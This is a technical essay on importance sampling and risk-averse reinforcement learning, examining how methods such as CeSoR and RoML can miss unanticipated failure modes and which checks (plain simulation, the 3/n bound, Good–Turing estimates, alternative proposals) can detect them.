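In the maze, CeSoR learned to take the long path. Its return averaged 2 over all episodes and −7 over the worst 5%, compared with 4 and −63 for an ordinary risk-neutral agent. Removing either the cross-entropy sampler or the gradual change in $\alpha'$ made the method fail. Without the sampler, the agent encountered the long path but preferred the short one, because guards were too rare to deter it.

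### What the three benchmarks leave out

Greenberg and colleagues tested CeSoR in three simulators. In each, the engineer chooses a small parametric family, and the search can change only that family's parameters.

| Benchmark | What the search can change | Examples of what stays fixed or is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded maze | Probability of a guard and average payment | Position of the guarded zone |
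| Driving behind another car | Frequencies of the leader's five actions | Vehicles behind, the leader's response to the agent |
| Allocating computer servers | Frequency of sudden load peaks | Size and shape of a peak, broken servers |

In the maze, the fixed position matters because training sends the agent down the long path in nearly every episode. Suppose a guard sometimes stood on that path after deployment. The risk-neutral agent would never meet this guard because it takes the short path, but the CeSoR agent would meet it whenever it was present. Training on the known hazard would therefore have increased the agent's exposure to a hazard that training didn't include.

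In the driving task, the agent follows another car for 30 seconds. Every 1.5 seconds, the leader drives straight, accelerates, slows down, changes lane or brakes hard. It brakes hard with a probability of only 0.2% per choice, so about 4% of episodes contain hard braking at least once. CeSoR made turns and hard braking more frequent, and its agent learned to keep a greater distance and use the accelerator and brake less often. The average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes was 28% lower than for the baselines.

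The proposal can make hard braking more common but cannot control when it happens, because all 20 choices in an episode are independent and have the same five frequencies. If the agent crashed only when the leader braked hard straight after changing lane, the search could raise the frequencies of both actions, but it would also produce many episodes with them in the wrong order. Neither the family nor the simulator includes a car behind the agent, so the left-hand failure in the running example cannot occur.

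In the server task, user requests arrive at about three per second, and the agent decides how many servers to pay for. A sudden peak doubles the arrival rate, which then falls back over several minutes. CeSoR reduced the average cost of the worst 1% of episodes by 44% compared with a risk-neutral agent and by 17% compared with GCVaR. It kept five servers running and added more during a peak, while GCVaR always ran eight. CeSoR's average cost was therefore 33% lower than GCVaR's.

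The cheaper policy depends on peaks being the same size as in training. Each server handles about one request per second, and a new one takes two minutes to start. After a normal peak, five servers build up a queue of about 57 requests before a new server can help, while eight build up none. If a peak raised the arrival rate by twice as much, five servers would have a queue of about 350 after two minutes, while the queue for eight would never exceed about 26. These queue lengths are averages calculated from the simulator's description, ignoring random fluctuations. The search could make normal peaks more frequent but not larger, so the agent never trained on larger ones.

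### A family that cannot produce exactly one peak

The parametric family in the server task fits badly even for normal peaks. A peak occurs on average once in 72 one-hour episodes, so about 1.4% of episodes contain one. If peaks cause the highest costs, nearly all of the worst 1% of episodes contain exactly one peak, and only about 1% of that group contain two or more.

The proposal draws the number of peaks from a binomial distribution, which describes how many times an event with a fixed probability occurs in a fixed number of trials. The best fit has the same average as the worst episodes, about one peak. The table compares the two, using values calculated from the stated peak rate.

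| Peaks in the episode | Among the worst 1% of episodes | Best-fitting binomial |
|---|---|---|
| None | Almost never | 37% |
| One | About 99% | 37% |
| Two or more | About 1% | 26% |

Raising the peak rate further would reduce the number of episodes without a peak but increase the number with several. A family with separate probabilities for no peak, one peak and several would solve this problem, but the engineer would have to know that one peak per episode was the important case.

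Training still helped because the binomial proposal produces peaks far more often than the base distribution does, but the fit made the search sensitive to its settings. The search worked when it refitted the proposal to the worst 5% to 20% of episodes but failed when it used the worst 30%.

A likely explanation is that peaks are rare. A first batch of 400 full-length episodes contains about six with a peak. The refit uses the worst 30%, or 120 episodes, so about 114 of them contain no peak, and the peak rate rises only slowly. In this task, half of each batch also comes from the base distribution, so even if the other half came from the best-fitting binomial, only about 32% of the batch would contain a peak, barely enough to fill the selected 30%.

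Greenberg and colleagues point out that this failure is easy to notice because the sampled episodes are on average no worse than ordinary ones. But if the search had found one type of peak and missed another, the sampled episodes would look as bad as expected.

### How little a rare failure counts in training

The base episodes in each batch are the main protection against hazards that the proposal neglects. The driving experiment used 500 training steps with 80 base episodes each, or 40,000 in total. A hazard that occurs in one episode per million would appear among them with probability

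$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{40{,}000} \approx 3.9\%.$$

If all 200,000 training episodes had come from the base distribution, the probability would have been 18%.

When a one-in-a-million failure appears in training, it affects one training step out of 500, and later steps may undo the change. The objective also gives the agent little incentive to prepare for such a failure, which makes up only a ten-thousandth of the worst 1% of episodes. Its loss would have to be about 1,000 times that of a typical bad episode to worsen the CVaR by 10%.

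Limiting the weights reduces its influence further. Suppose that a hazard has base probability $p$ and that the proposal draws it $k$ times less often. Its correct weight in the proposal's episodes is $k$, but CeSoR uses at most 5. With a fifth of the episodes coming from the base distribution, the expected total weight of the hazard is

$$0.2\,p + 0.8\,\frac{p}{k}\times 5 = p\left(0.2 + \frac{4}{k}\right) \qquad \text{for } k \ge 5.$$

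With the correct weights, the total would be $p$. The table shows some examples, including a hazard that the proposal makes more common.

| Frequency under the proposal | Correct weight | Weight used | Influence on training, relative to correct weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times higher | 0.02 | 0.2 | 8.2 |
| Unchanged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 times lower | 10 | 5 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 times lower | 1,000 | 5 | 0.2 |

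A hazard that the search oversamples can therefore have about 41 times as much influence, relative to its true frequency, as one that it undersamples (8.2 divided by 0.2). Without the limits, a left-hand failure under the tilt $N(3,1)$ from the running example would have a weight above a million, and a single one could ruin the policy in one step.

But CeSoR could avoid extreme weights without losing the neglected hazards. The engineer could calculate every episode's weight using the density of the whole batch, $0.2p + 0.8q$, instead of the distribution that episode came from. As with any defensive mixture, the weight then cannot exceed 1/0.2, which is also 5. A neglected failure among the base episodes would get a weight of almost 5 instead of 1, and its expected influence would be correct. It would not appear more often, so the chance of seeing it at all would still be 3.9%.

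### RoML and newer methods

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to agents that must adapt to many related tasks. For example, a simulated robot must learn to run with different body masses and can discover its current mass only by moving. The paper's method, RoML (robust meta-reinforcement learning), uses the cross-entropy method to find the tasks with the lowest returns and sample them more often. It then trains on the whole batch instead of only its worst part.

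The experiments covered variants of three simulated robots, with two base algorithms and between one and ten task variables. RoML raised the average return over the worst 5% of tasks in all 18 comparisons. On a running robot with variable mass, this return rose from 1,072 to 1,259 with one base algorithm, but in a test with ten variables and the other algorithm, it rose only from 1,140 to 1,141. RoML raised the average return over all tasks in five of the 18 comparisons.

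Most of these experiments change each task variable through a beta distribution, a flexible family on the interval from 0 to 1. RoML uses a version with a single parameter $\phi$, whose density is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{x}{1-x}\right)^{2\phi - 1}.$$

With $\phi = 0.5$ this is the uniform distribution, which is the base distribution here. For any other value, the density rises steadily from one end to the other. It is an exponential tilt of the uniform distribution with the statistic $T(x) = \log\frac{x}{1-x}$, so it has the same weakness as the tilts described earlier.

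If $\phi = 0.8$, the 5% of tasks nearest the upper end receive about 38% of the draws. The 5% nearest the lower end receive only 0.27%, about one nineteenth of their share under the base distribution. This suits a robot that has trouble only with heavy bodies. If very light and very heavy bodies were equally difficult, the average difficult task would lie in the middle. The exact cross-entropy fit would then be $\phi = 0.5$, and the search would not favour difficult tasks.

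Greenberg and colleagues acknowledge that a family with one peak can favour hard tasks only around that peak, and that choosing a family is difficult when tasks have no natural order, because results at one setting are then no guide to results at nearby settings. With several variables, they use an independent beta distribution for each, which cannot single out a dangerous combination, such as a heavy body with low damping.

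RoML uses importance weights to fit the proposal but not to train the agent. This makes sense if the proposal matches the worst tasks, since that is the mix the agent is supposed to train on. But if the family covers only half of the worst tasks, the agent trains mainly on that half, and no weights correct the imbalance. In the robot experiments, 20% of each batch still comes from the base distribution.

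*Model Predictive Task Sampling for Efficient and Robust Adaptation* (2025) introduces a newer method that uses a model to predict how risky each task is. In a test on the running robot with variable mass, it outperformed RoML both in average return, by about 10%, and on the worst 5% of tasks. This pattern did not hold with a different base algorithm. Its successor, *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling* (2026), reports an improvement of more than 40% over ordinary training on the worst 10% of tasks in a lunar-landing simulation with variable engine strength. Unlike RoML's beta family, a risk model can in principle identify dangerous tasks at both ends of a range. But it has to learn from tasks the agent has already tried, using only the variables that describe them.

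Other methods change how the agent learns instead of which hazards it meets. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) points out that cross-entropy sampling requires partial or full control over the randomness in the environment, which an engineer may not have. *Return Capping* (2025) keeps all the episodes in the policy update instead of wasting most of them. This uses the available episodes better but does not add unanticipated failures to them.

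*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard parametric family for extreme values, to the largest losses in each sample and uses the fit to estimate the CVaR. If the approximation is unsuitable, the method uses the plain average of the worst episodes instead. The fit can predict losses larger than any observed, provided they follow the same pattern. For example, it might extrapolate from mild to severe front-end collisions. But if no car in the simulation was ever hit from behind, the fit has no data for estimating the loss from such a crash.

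### When avoiding one failure causes another

How much harm a neglected failure does depends on whether the defences against the different failures compete. Consider an invented example with two hazards. Hazard A has an initial probability of 0.00135 and hazard B one of 0.000687, the same as the right-hand and left-hand failures in the running example. The agent has a safety margin of 6 units to divide between them, and each unit reduces the corresponding risk by a factor of $e$. If $a$ is the margin against A, the total risk is

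$$0.00135\,e^{-a} + 0.000687\,e^{-(6-a)}.$$

For example, a car that brakes early and hard is less likely to hit the vehicle in front but more likely to be hit from behind.

The total risk is lowest at $a = 3.34$, where the two terms are equal. An agent trained only on A uses the entire margin against A. The table also includes an agent trained on both hazards, but with A having 41 times as much influence relative to its true frequency, which CeSoR's limits on the weights allow.

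| Training | Margin against A | Margin against B | Risk from A | Risk from B | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hazards, correctly weighted | 3.34 | 2.66 | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $4.8 \times 10^{-5}$ | $9.6 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Both hazards, A counted 41 times as much | 5.19 | 0.81 | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ | $3.1 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| Hazard A only | 6 | 0 | $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-4}$ |

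An agent trained only on failure A is 14 times less likely to fail that way than the best policy, but its total risk is 7 times higher. If the engineer tests the agent with the same proposal used in training, the engineer will see only the improvement.

Giving A too much influence has a similar but smaller effect. If A counts $c$ times as much as it should, its risk falls by a factor of $\sqrt c$ and the risk from B rises by the same factor, so the total risk is

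$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt c + \frac{1}{\sqrt c}\right)$$

times the minimum. With $c = 41$ this is 3.3. Once $c$ exceeds about 205, the agent ignores B completely. Moderate errors are fairly harmless. Even if A counts four times as much as it should, the total risk rises by only 25%.

Sometimes a single defence works against both hazards. A longer following distance gives the car more time to react when the vehicle in front stops, and it reduces the danger from behind by allowing gentler braking. If every unit of margin protected fully against both hazards, neglecting B during training would do no harm, because an agent trained only on A would still use all 6 units and reduce both risks about 400-fold.

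Even partial overlap between the protections against A and B greatly reduces the penalty for ignoring B. If each unit of margin against A also provides half a unit against B, training only on A leads to a total risk of $3.8 \times 10^{-5}$, which is 26% above the minimum of $3.0 \times 10^{-5}$. Without overlap, ignoring B raises the total risk by a factor of 7 over the minimum.

The CeSoR driving agent seems closer to this second case. It learned to keep a longer distance and brake less often, which should also reduce crashes from behind, though the simulator had no vehicle behind it to test this. The reward included a term for smooth acceleration, which discouraged following closely and braking sharply. The server agent is closer to the first case, because each spare server costs money and having fewer leaves less protection against larger peaks.

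### Training against one attack and testing against another

A direct test of how well defences transfer would train two otherwise identical agents on different hazard families, then expose both to a hazard that only one had encountered in training. The experiments with CeSoR and RoML don't do this, because their test episodes come from the same base distribution as the hazards used in training. The closest evidence comes from research on adversarial attacks, in which a program searches for inputs that make a system fail.

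The most relevant experiment is in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026), which trained simulated walking and running robots with six defences and tested each against three kinds of attack that slightly falsify the robot's observations. In SA-RL, a neural network chooses the false observation directly. In PA-AD, a network chooses a harmful action and then computes an observation that should make the robot take it. Robust SARSA trains a network to predict the value of actions and uses it to find harmful observations.

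Two of the defences train the robot against a learned attacker, SA-RL in one and PA-AD in the other. The table shows the lowest reward that each attack achieved, averaged over the middle half of the episodes. Higher values mean a more robust robot.

| Training attack | Robot | No attack | Tested on SA-RL | Tested on PA-AD | Tested on Robust SARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-RL type | HalfCheetah | 5,401 | 343 | 447 | 974 |
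| SA-RL type | Hopper | 3,261 | 1,452 | 896 | 869 |
| SA-RL type | Walker2d | 6,132 | 379 | 418 | 222 |
| PA-AD type | HalfCheetah | 4,294 | 1,934 | 2,115 | 2,577 |
| PA-AD type | Hopper | 3,106 | 772 | 856 | 615 |
| PA-AD type | Walker2d | 5,781 | 4,701 | 3,737 | 1,624 |

The results are weak evidence against narrow specialisation, in which training protects only against the familiar attack. Robots that had specialised this way should do best against the type of attack they had trained on. They did so in two of the six cases, both with Hopper, which is what one would expect by chance. The unfamiliar Robust SARSA attack reduced the reward much more than the other two in the last row, but did the least damage in the first. The Walker2d results also varied widely, with standard deviations often above 1,000.

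The attacks search differently, but they all falsify the same observations within the same limit, so they are like different proposals over the same hazard variables. The experiment does not show how a robot trained on false observations would handle a slippery floor or a broken joint.

The defence that Andam and colleagues propose calculates how far any false observation within a set limit could shift the robot's actions. It then applies importance weights to ordinary training episodes to estimate the return under the worst shifts, so it doesn't train against any particular attacker. This gave the highest reward under the strongest attack for all three robots. For Hopper, the figure was 1,569, compared with 1,129 for the next best defence. Without an attack, however, Hopper's reward was 2,600, the lowest of the six defences. The method covers every attack within the chosen limit without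 a list of attack types, but the engineer still has to decide which observations can be wrong and by how much.

Another way to broaden training is to use several attackers at once, as in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020), by Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues. A population of attackers resembles a mixture proposal, since each member can exploit a different weakness. But the range of hazards is still limited by the ways the attackers can interfere. If all of them can only push the robot, for example, none can give it a faulty sensor reading.

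Image recognition offers evidence about more varied attacks. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) observed that most defences for image classifiers had been tested only against small changes to pixel values, limited by a standard mathematical distance. They introduced four new kinds of attack and found that existing defences "provide little robustness to unforeseen attacks". This is a reason not to rely on defences to transfer, but it supports only by analogy the claim that training an agent on one family of hazards leaves it exposed to another. Unlike a classifier, an agent can slow down or keep its distance, and these precautions may work against many hazards.

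*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) examines a Go program that had been through repeated rounds of adversarial training, each with new attackers. The original attack relied on cyclic patterns of stones. To test whether the defence was general, the researchers trained further attackers to defeat the defended program. One started from the original attacker and another from an early version of it. Both also used cyclic attacks, the second in a more complex form, so they test robustness to new variants of a known weakness more than to an unrelated one. The comparison with rare hazards is also loose because an opponent, unlike a gust of wind, chooses its moves to exploit the agent.

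Training new attackers matters because an attack tuned to one agent may work badly on another. Andam and colleagues ran 432 versions of the PA-AD attack against each of six defences and found little overlap among the strongest 5% for each defence. An engineer who tested a new agent only with the attacks that worked best on an old one could therefore wrongly conclude that it was robust. Average results can also mislead. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best average reward across the attacks still failed catastrophically under some of them, while another agent had no such failures.

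## Testing whether a failure mode has been missed

A proposal can appear to work well even when it misses a failure mode, whether the engineer uses it to estimate a probability or to train an agent. The checks that take the least computation reuse existing runs, but they cannot determine whether a mode has been missed. Detecting a missed mode requires something from outside the proposal, such as plain simulation runs, a second search, or an assumption about the shape of the failure set.

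### Why the usual diagnostics look healthy

Engineers usually judge a weighted estimate by its standard error, a plot of its weights and its effective sample size,

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2},$$

which equals the number of draws when all the weights are the same. A region with no draws adds nothing to any of the three.

In the running example, a typical batch of 10,000 draws from the tilted proposal $N(3,1)$ contains about 5,000 failures, all on the right. These failures have an effective sample size of about 2,300, and the largest weight is less than 0.1% of the total, but the estimate is still a third too low. (Figures here and below are calculated from the normal distribution.)

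Fitting the proposal more closely to the right-hand region makes the diagnostics more misleading. If the proposal matched the failures there exactly, every weight would be 0.00135 and the estimated error would be zero, but a third of the failure probability would still be missing. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) tests this in 16 dimensions with a target made of eight separate components. A proposal that matched one component missed 87% of the probability, yet its effective sample size was at least 98% of the number of draws. Trained normalizing flows that covered two components missed 78% to 87%, with effective sample sizes of 91% to 97%.

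A low effective sample size is still a useful warning that importance sampling is malfunctioning, but a high one does not necessarily mean it is working well (*Advances in Importance Sampling*, 2021). Elvira, Martino and Robert argue in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (2018) that the formula rests on so many approximations that it is hard to regard as even a reasonable estimate of what it is supposed to measure.

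The average weight over all draws, including harmless ones, should be close to 1. For $N(3,1)$ it is usually somewhat lower, because the proposal rarely samples the left half of the base distribution. But the ideal proposal also has a low average weight, only 0.002, because it draws no harmless values. A low average therefore shows that the proposal rarely samples some part of the base distribution, but that part may not contain any failures.

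Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove a general result against using the estimated variance as a diagnostic. For any tolerance, there is a sample size at which the estimated variance very probably falls below it, and this size is the same for every problem, however bad the proposal. Their bound on that size is extremely large, so the theorem is more a conceptual objection than a practical one. They suspect that other diagnostics that depend on the accuracy of an importance sampling estimate have the same flaw.

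They suggest a different statistic, the largest weight divided by the sum of the weights, averaged over repeated batches. They consider the sample large enough if this is below about 0.01. They also give a counterexample, in which half of the target's probability lies on one point that the proposal hardly ever draws. The same thing happens in the running example, where the statistic for 10,000 draws from $N(3,1)$ is about 0.0008, well below the threshold.

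### How many draws the proposal needs

Chatterjee and Diaconis also show how many draws are enough. For a rare event, the number is roughly

$$n \approx e^{D(q^*,\,q)}, \qquad D(q^*,q) = E_{q^*}\!\left[\log\frac{p(X)}{\ell\,q(X)}\right],$$

where $D$ is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal from the ideal one. The table applies this to $N(3,1)$.

| Failures to estimate | Divergence | Draws suggested |
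|---|---|---|
| Right region only | 1.3 | 4 |
| Left region only | 22.2 | 4.3 billion |
| Both | 7.7 | 2,200 |

The figure of 2,200 draws for both regions is badly wrong. With that many, the engineer would almost certainly see no left-hand failure and would estimate 0.00135.

The theorem is sound, but it requires the logarithm in the formula to stay close to its average for most failures. It does within each region, where its standard deviation is about 0.8. Across both regions, the logarithm is near 0.8 for two-thirds of the failures and near 21 for the rest. The average, 7.7, is far from both values and smaller than the standard deviation, 9.6. Moving from one standard deviation below the average to one above changes the suggested sample size from less than one draw to about 32 million.

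Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, replace the average with an exact condition. Let $Y$ be a random failure from the base distribution. In a sequence of ever harder problems, the estimate converges to the truth in relative terms if and only if

$$\frac{w(Y)}{n\,\ell} \to 0 \quad \text{in probability.}$$

Nearly every failure that could happen in deployment must have a small weight compared with the sum of all the weights. For 10,000 draws, $n\ell$ is about 20. Right-hand failures have weights of at most 0.011, but left-hand failures, which make up a third of all failures, have weights of at least 1.3 million.

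Neither result gives an engineer a test to run on the proposal's own draws. Estimating the divergence from draws of $N(3,1)$ gives the right region's value, which suggests that four draws are enough.

### Checking the weights of independent failures

The condition of Beh and colleagues suggests a test for an engineer who already has failures from another source, such as plain simulation or an earlier search. The engineer calculates $w(x)$ for each failure and compares it with $n\ell$, using the current estimate of $\ell$. This needs no new simulation, and a single left-hand failure would be enough to show that $N(3,1)$ misses a failure mode. *Gradients should stay on Path* (2022) makes the same distinction for flows. An effective sample size computed from the flow's own samples is insensitive to missing modes, while one computed from samples of the target can detect them, but those samples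 may be very hard to obtain.

A few failures from plain simulation can reveal a failure mode that the proposal has missed. If a proposal neglects a share $s$ of all failures, the probability that $k$ independent failures all fall outside that share is $(1-s)^k$. With eight failures, the probability of missing the left region's 34% share is 4%. Collecting eight failures takes about 3,900 plain runs. If 30 failures include none from the neglected share, the engineer can be 95% confident that this share is below 10%.

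These percentages hold only if the failures follow the base distribution. Failures from an earlier search can show that the proposal misses something, but if they all have small weights, both searches may have missed the same failure mode.

The coverage metric of Kruse and colleagues also relies on reference failures from plain simulation. Their second measure sorts the reference failures into bins and counts the bins where the proposal's share differs significantly from the reference share. This can catch a region that the proposal reaches but samples too rarely. It matters whether the engineer compares the hazard variables or what happened to the aircraft, as with the F-16's missing ground collisions.

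### Plain simulation and the 3/n bound

Plain simulation can limit the probability of missed failures without any assumption about where they are. Suppose that all the failures outside the known modes have a combined probability $r$. As with the traffic categories earlier, $n$ independent runs from the base distribution have only a 5% chance of missing them all when $nr$ is about 3. If the engineer sees no new kind of failure in $n$ runs, it follows with 95% confidence that

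$$r \le \frac{3}{n}.$$

The table shows what this costs if each run takes ten seconds and the engineer has 100 processors.

| Missed probability to rule out | Plain runs without a new failure | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50 minutes |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3.5 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 347 days |

Measuring the probability of a rare failure takes many more samples than ruling the failure out. Estimating a probability of one in a million with an error of 10% takes about 100 million samples, according to the rule of thumb in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026).

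An experiment in *Bayesian Sequential Quantum Amplitude Estimation for Rare-Event Structural Failure Probability* (2026) agrees well with the bound. The failure probability was about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the formula requires 200,000 runs. When plain Monte Carlo was repeated 30 times, every repetition contained a failure only at the largest sample size tried, 256,000, which produced an average of 3.7 failures per repetition.

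The bound covers all missed modes together, regardless of their number or shape. But it holds only for the agent tested, so the engineer has to repeat the test after retraining. It also assumes that the engineer would recognise a new kind of failure. If the log records only "collision", the engineer can't tell hitting the car in front from being hit from behind. The test also can't reveal a cause that the hazard list left out.

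In a batch with a defensive component, only the draws from that component count as plain runs. If 1,000 of 10,000 draws come from the base distribution, the bound is 3/1,000, which is more than the entire failure probability in the running example.

### Comparing families and starting points

When plain simulation takes too much computation, the engineer can estimate the same probability with another proposal family or another starting point. This can reveal a missed failure mode, as in an experiment by Arief and colleagues on a two-dimensional problem with two dominating points. The failure probability was as low as $4 \times 10^{-24}$ at one setting. Cross-entropy with a single normal distribution found only one of the points, and its estimates were about 50% too low, although the reported relative error was below 5% in most cases. A mixture of two normal distributions gave accurate estimates.

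Arief and colleagues knew the right answer in their first test but not in their second, in which an automated car follows a car driven by a person. The hazard variables are 15 random actions by the lead car over 60 seconds. A single normal distribution and adaptive multilevel splitting both gave stable estimates, while a mixture of 64 normal distributions gave a higher one. They concluded that the first two methods had underestimated the answer.

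The higher estimate is more trustworthy. An unbiased estimate that cannot be negative exceeds $k$ times the true value with probability at most $1/k$ (Markov's inequality), so it is more than ten times too high in at most one batch in ten. No such bound applies to low estimates, and a proposal that neglects a region can give an estimate that is too low nearly every time. One large weight can still make an estimate somewhat too high, so the engineer should check how many runs account for the difference.

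Changing the starting point can also reveal a missed failure mode. In the running example, a cross-entropy search from $N(3,1)$ ends on the right and gives 0.00135, while one from $N(-3,1)$ ends on the left and gives 0.00069. The two searches found different failures, so the correct total is the sum of their estimates, not the average. Trying every direction is easy with one variable but harder with 202, which give 404 directions along the axes alone.

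Agreement between methods is weaker evidence than disagreement. In the two-dimensional problem, the splitting estimate was also 30% to 40% too low, so an engineer who compared it only with the estimate from the single normal distribution would have seen two roughly similar wrong answers. Methods that use the same score function, such as one that measures only the gap in front, can also miss the same failure mode, so changing the score may reveal more than changing the proposal family.

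### Searching for different kinds of failure

Another approach is to look for new failures directly, without trying to estimate their probability. Adaptive stress testing treats the simulator's disturbances as the moves of an opponent and uses reinforcement learning to choose them. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) defines the goal as the most likely sequence of states and disturbances that ends in a chosen set of events $E$, such as collisions:

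$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_t} P(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t) \quad \text{subject to } s_t \in E.$$

Finding the most likely failure reveals little about the others. In the running example, a perfect search for it would return an error of 3 every time. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that adaptive stress testing tends in practice to rediscover the same types of failure, and to find scenarios in which the tested car could not have avoided the crash. When they added knowledge about driving to the search's reward, it found a larger and more varied set of failures. A simpler remedy is to remove the known failures from $E$ and search again. With front-end crashes removed, the most likely failure in the running example is an error of −3.2.

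Quality-diversity algorithms search for a varied set of runs. The engineer picks a few features of a run, such as the smallest gaps in front and behind, and divides their values into a grid. The algorithm stores the run closest to failure in each cell and makes new runs by altering the stored ones. It therefore keeps a run in which the rear gap shrinks even if other runs are much closer to a front-end crash. If the engineer had not thought to include the rear gap, that run would share a cell with harmless ones and the algorithm could discard it.

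The number of failures is a poor measure of how varied they are. *Dynasto* (2026), a testing method for driving software, found roughly 200 distinct failures per system, which clustering grouped into about 12 patterns. Searching over the initial conditions as well as the other vehicles' behaviour produced about 22% more clusters than changing the behaviour alone. Adding hazard variables can reveal failures that a better search over the existing variables would miss.

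A diversity search can prove that a proposal missed a failure mode, but it can't rule out others. It also doesn't give the probability of the failures it finds. To estimate that, the engineer has to add a component to the proposal at the new failure and run the estimation again.

### Estimating the kinds not yet seen

The failures already found contain some information about the ones still missing. If many kinds have turned up exactly once, more kinds probably remain. Böhme applies this idea from ecology to fuzzing, the testing of software with large numbers of generated inputs, in *STADS* (2018). The Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing developed while breaking Enigma codes, gives the probability that the next input belongs to an unseen kind as

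$$\hat U = \frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in $n$ inputs. Its mean squared error is below $1/n$.

This estimator could distinguish the two cases in Koopman's argument about heavy tails. His billion-mile test produces 1,000 surprises. If there are 100,000 equally common kinds, about 990 kinds appear exactly once, so the estimated probability that the next surprise will be of a new kind is 99%, which is correct. If there are 100 kinds, each appears about ten times, so almost certainly none appears exactly once and the estimate is zero.

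The kinds of behaviour counted need not be failures. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) points out that if a test campaign has exposed no error, the estimator gives an upper bound on the probability that the next input exposes one. For example, if 10,000 plain runs are all safe and five kinds of behaviour appeared only once, the estimated probability that the next run shows a new kind, dangerous or not, is 5/10,000, or 0.0005. This is an estimate, not a 95% bound, and it covers failures only if a failure would be a new kind of behaviour.

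The result applies only to the distribution that produced the runs. In 10,000 draws from $N(3,1)$, about 5,000 are front-end crashes and no kind of failure occurs exactly once, so the estimated probability of a new kind is zero. This estimate is almost right for further draws from $N(3,1)$, where the left region has probability $2.8 \times 10^{-10}$, but in deployment that region has probability 0.00069.

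Adaptive search also breaks the method, because its samples do not come from one fixed distribution. Suppose 1,000 plain runs include one rear-end crash and no other kind of failure seen only once. The estimate is 0.001. If an adaptive search then produces 50 variations of this crash, the crash is no longer a singleton and the estimate drops to zero, although the engineer has learned nothing about other kinds of failure. The estimator should therefore use only the plain runs.

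### Upper bounds that count unexplored hazards as dangerous

The checks so far treat a hazard as harmless until a run shows otherwise. Deep-PrAE, the classifier-based upper bound of Arief and colleagues from the section on mixtures, instead treats every hazard setting as a failure unless a safe run rules that out. This gives an outer approximation of the failure set. Under orthogonal monotonicity, the assumption that a more extreme hazard is never safer, each safe run rules out failure in the whole rectangle between itself and the origin. The engineer adjusts the classifier's threshold until everything the classifier labels safe lies inside these rectangles.

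One could use the rectangles without a classifier, but their jagged outline creates many unnecessary dominating points, so the bound takes more computation. In the car-following test, the rectangles produced 5,644 dominating points and the classifier produced 42.

The running example violates the assumption if "more extreme" means only "larger", as an earlier section showed, and the supposed upper bound falls below the true value. But Arief and colleagues note that the method extends to the whole space, with extremeness measured outwards from the origin. That version fits the running example, and the table shows its bound for two sets of safe runs.

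| Most extreme safe runs | Upper bound | Compared with the true 0.00204 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 and −3.1 | 0.0028 | 1.4 times |
| 2.9 and −1 | 0.16 | 79 times |

In the second row, the search has explored only the right side properly. The tilted proposal would give an estimate of 0.00135 with a small reported error, but Deep-PrAE gives a bound so high that the engineer has to investigate the left side.

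The bound becomes hard to tighten as the number of variables grows, because a safe run rules out failure only at settings that are no more extreme in any variable. For two independent random settings of 15 variables, the probability that the first is more extreme than the second in all 15 is one in 32,768. With 202 variables, it is about $10^{-61}$. Arief and colleagues recommend collecting safe runs close to the failure boundary because these rule out much more than random ones do.

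In the car-following test, the paper reports that about 1,000 runs and 400 seconds would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below $10^{-8}$, compared with 3.7 months for plain Monte Carlo. However, it describes this task only as close to monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply. A driving simulator can easily violate monotonicity, because braking harder may prevent one crash and cause another.

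### Two families that disagree by a third

Suppose an engineer in the running example draws 10,000 samples from each of two fitted proposals. The tilted one, $N(3,1)$, gives a failure probability of 0.00135 with an estimated error of 2%. The wide one, a normal distribution with mean 1.005 and standard deviation 3.2, gives 0.00204 with an error of 3%. The estimates are almost ten standard errors apart, so ordinary sampling noise cannot explain the difference.

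The engineer should first check which runs produce the excess in the higher estimate. If one or two runs accounted for all of it, the next step would be to repeat the batch. Here, about 900 of the runs producing the excess are failures at −3.2 or below, and none contributes more than 0.0000045, so the excess is real.

The second step is to calculate the tilted proposal's weights at those 900 failures. The weights are all above a million, so the tilted proposal could not have found these failures in any practical number of draws. Replaying a few of the runs shows the car braking for no reason and being hit from behind. None of this required a new batch of simulations.

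The engineer should discard the lower estimate, because averaging the two would give 0.0017, which is wrong. The engineer should also add a component at −3.2 to both the estimation and training proposals.

The wide proposal found one missed mode, but there may be others. If the engineer will accept missed failures that add at most 10% to the total, the 3/n bound requires about 15,000 plain runs with no third kind of failure. Those runs should contain about 30 failures of the two known kinds, and their count provides an independent check on the estimate of 0.00204.

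If retraining then makes both crashes 100 times rarer, the 15,000 runs no longer apply because the agent has changed. Repeating the check to the same relative standard takes about 1.5 million runs.
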